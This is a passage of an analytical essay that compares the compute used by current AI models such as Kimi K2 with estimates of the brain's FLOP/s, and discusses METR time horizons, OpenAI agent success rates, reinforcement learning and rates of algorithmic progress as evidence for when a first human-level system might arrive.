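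At human reading speed, Kimi K2 uses about a three-thousandth of Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s estimate for the brain, which is well below even his low estimate of 1e13 FLOP/s. But training it took three times the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime. A person would need about 100,000 years to read the training text without a break.

The best closed models are probably larger, but outsiders don't know by how much. Nesov guesses that some of Anthropic's Claude Opus models have about 450 billion active parameters. A model of that size would use 4.5e12 FLOP/s at reading speed, still about 200 times less than 1e15.

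Cannell's point about memory also applies to real models. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K2 fills a terabyte, which requires 13 graphics chips with 80 gigabytes each. At about 1e15 FLOP/s per chip, their combined rating is 1.3e16 FLOP/s. So the smallest such machine that can run the model has 13 times the brain's estimated FLOP/s, although one copy working at reading speed uses a tiny fraction of it. The owner uses the spare capacity to serve many people at once.

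### Compute that the reading-speed figure leaves out

Reading speed is a fair comparison for reading, but current systems solve hard problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, often making several attempts at once. If 100 copies of Kimi K2 each produced 100 tokens a second, together they would use 6.4e14 FLOP/s, close to the figure for the brain. The same model can use 3e11 or 6e14 FLOP/s, depending on how its operator runs it.

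Carlsmith's tasks have deadlines, so dividing the total FLOP a system spends on a task by the time allowed gives the average FLOP/s it needs. A system that spends 1e18 FLOP on a software problem and has an hour to solve it needs about 3e14 FLOP/s. The total should include every attempt, including the failed ones, and the tests the system runs on its own code. But a developer can choose between a large model run briefly and a small one run for longer, so the first system to meet the deadline may not be the one with the lowest FLOP/s.

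OpenAI's staff already use a lot of this extra processing. In October 2026 the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). We can turn this into a very rough compute figure by supposing an average price of $10 per million tokens:

tokens: $2,400 ÷ $10 × 1 million = 2.4e8 a day, or about 2,800 a second

compute: 2,800 × 6.4e10 ≈ 2e14 FLOP/s

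This estimate uses Kimi K2's FLOP per token, so a model ten times as large would need 2e15. The true figure could be much lower, because agents repeatedly reread the same material and a computer can store much of that work. Even so, a typical OpenAI researcher may already use about as much compute, averaged over the day, as Carlsmith estimates for a brain. Researchers at the 90th percentile used nearly ten times as much. OpenAI still describes people as central to its research, which suggests that more compute for running today's agents would not by itself turn them into complete researchers.

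Kimi K2 also can't do everything a brain does. Its 3e11 FLOP/s is enough for the tasks it performs well at that speed, such as summarising a letter, though they may need less. The calculation gives no upper or lower limit for the tasks it fails, and those tasks would determine what the first complete system needs.

### When a system counts as the first

"The first system that does the brain's tasks" may have no clear date, because AI systems acquire different abilities at different times. People can date the first powered flight because a machine either leaves the ground under control or doesn't.

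Carlsmith's examples show this. Besides the hour-long software problem and the review for *Nature*, they include getting a perfect score in six hours on new problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. He chose the software and reviewing tasks before GPT-3 came out, and joked in a note that GPT-3 could perhaps already do the reviewing, depending on one's opinion of peer review.

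AI models can now often complete software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

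Models do worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's actual work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

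AI abilities also vary across tasks within one job. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

That last figure implies a time horizon of about three hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. A ninefold gap is a little over three doublings, which would take about 11 months at METR's rate. If both horizons grow equally fast, the choice of tasks would therefore move the date of the "first" system by roughly a year.

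In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that tests with automatic scoring favour clear-cut problems over the messy ones in real jobs. He compares forecasts based on METR's measurements with OpenAI's internal data, and finds that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is a strong argument against reading a 27-hour horizon as the ability to replace an employee for three days, but a weaker one for slow progress, since OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and its rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

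Carlsmith's definition covers any task a typical brain can perform, so the date a system meets it would depend on whichever task AI learns last. Developers might never train for that task if it has no commercial value. A forecaster interested in the economy would do better to name particular kinds of work and estimate a date and a compute figure for each. There may also be no single first system, because a company could combine several models that each do some of the tasks.

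### How much compute says about capability

Kaplan's figure makes it harder to infer a model's abilities from its training compute. A 2026 model trained with under 1e26 FLOP used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4 did three years earlier. At Ho and colleagues' rate, three years of algorithmic progress would make each FLOP about 216 times as effective, so better methods contributed far more to these models than extra compute did.

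backslashN cites a clarification by Anthropic that the 1e26 limit includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Nesov points out that "most" allows for exceptions, which could include Fable and Mythos, the company's strongest models. His working guess for Fable 5.0 is 3e26 FLOP. If the first human-level system is one of a company's strongest models, it will take more compute than the company's typical model.

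Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between a model's pretraining and what it can do. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text, so a lower loss is better. An article on the Chinese news site IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures that Kaplan compared with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
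|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 predict text about as well as GPT-4o but score much higher, because they had much more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but scores lower than o1 and o3. Someone judging by pretraining alone would have expected GPT-4.5 to do a difficult task before o3 did. The first system to do a given job might likewise have almost the same size and pretraining as an earlier one that couldn't do it.

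Efficiency estimates also depend on the scale of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture of experts saves only about a tenth of the compute in a run of 1e20 FLOP but makes a run of 1e25 FLOP four times as efficient. A researcher who measured the gain on small models would overestimate the compute needed for the first large system that used the method.

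The choice of rate matters even more over several years. A run of 1e26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7e28 FLOP with 2020 methods if progress is threefold a year, and to about 5e30 if it is sixfold. The higher figure is half of Cotra's short-horizon median, so present models are either far below her lowest neural-network estimate or close to it, depending on which measurement of progress one accepts.

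The rate may also change. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, expects that progress could speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Newsroom America cites a METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If the pace doubled in the earlier example, the sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold. With the largest run still tripling each year, the first system would arrive in about one year instead of 1.6 and take 3e26 FLOP to train instead of 6e26.

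### If the first system is not a language model

Kimi K2 has at least 100 times fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, and it has no spikes or dendrites. If a model of this kind were the first to succeed, we would know how much compute the first system used, but not how much a model would need if it had a connection for every synapse or learned as efficiently as a child.

Evidence from working systems also depends on the assumption that the first complete system will descend from them. The rapid growth of METR's time horizons and the amount of money behind language models both support that assumption. Byrnes rejects it and expects a brain-like algorithm to succeed instead. If he is right, the compute used by today's models is poor evidence of how much the first system will need.

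Cannell's view lies between these. He expected the first AGI to be a somewhat brain-like network running on graphics chips. He expected later ones to be more brain-like and to run on hardware that combines memory and processing, as synapses seem to do. If he is right, the first system's FLOP/s would be a poor guide to the FLOP/s of its successors.

The disagreement about which approach will succeed affects the estimate more than most disputes about neurons do. A year of training on Byrnes's single gaming chip would use less than a thousandth of the compute used to train Kimi K2, and at most 1/40,000 of the compute used in any training run above 1e26 FLOP.
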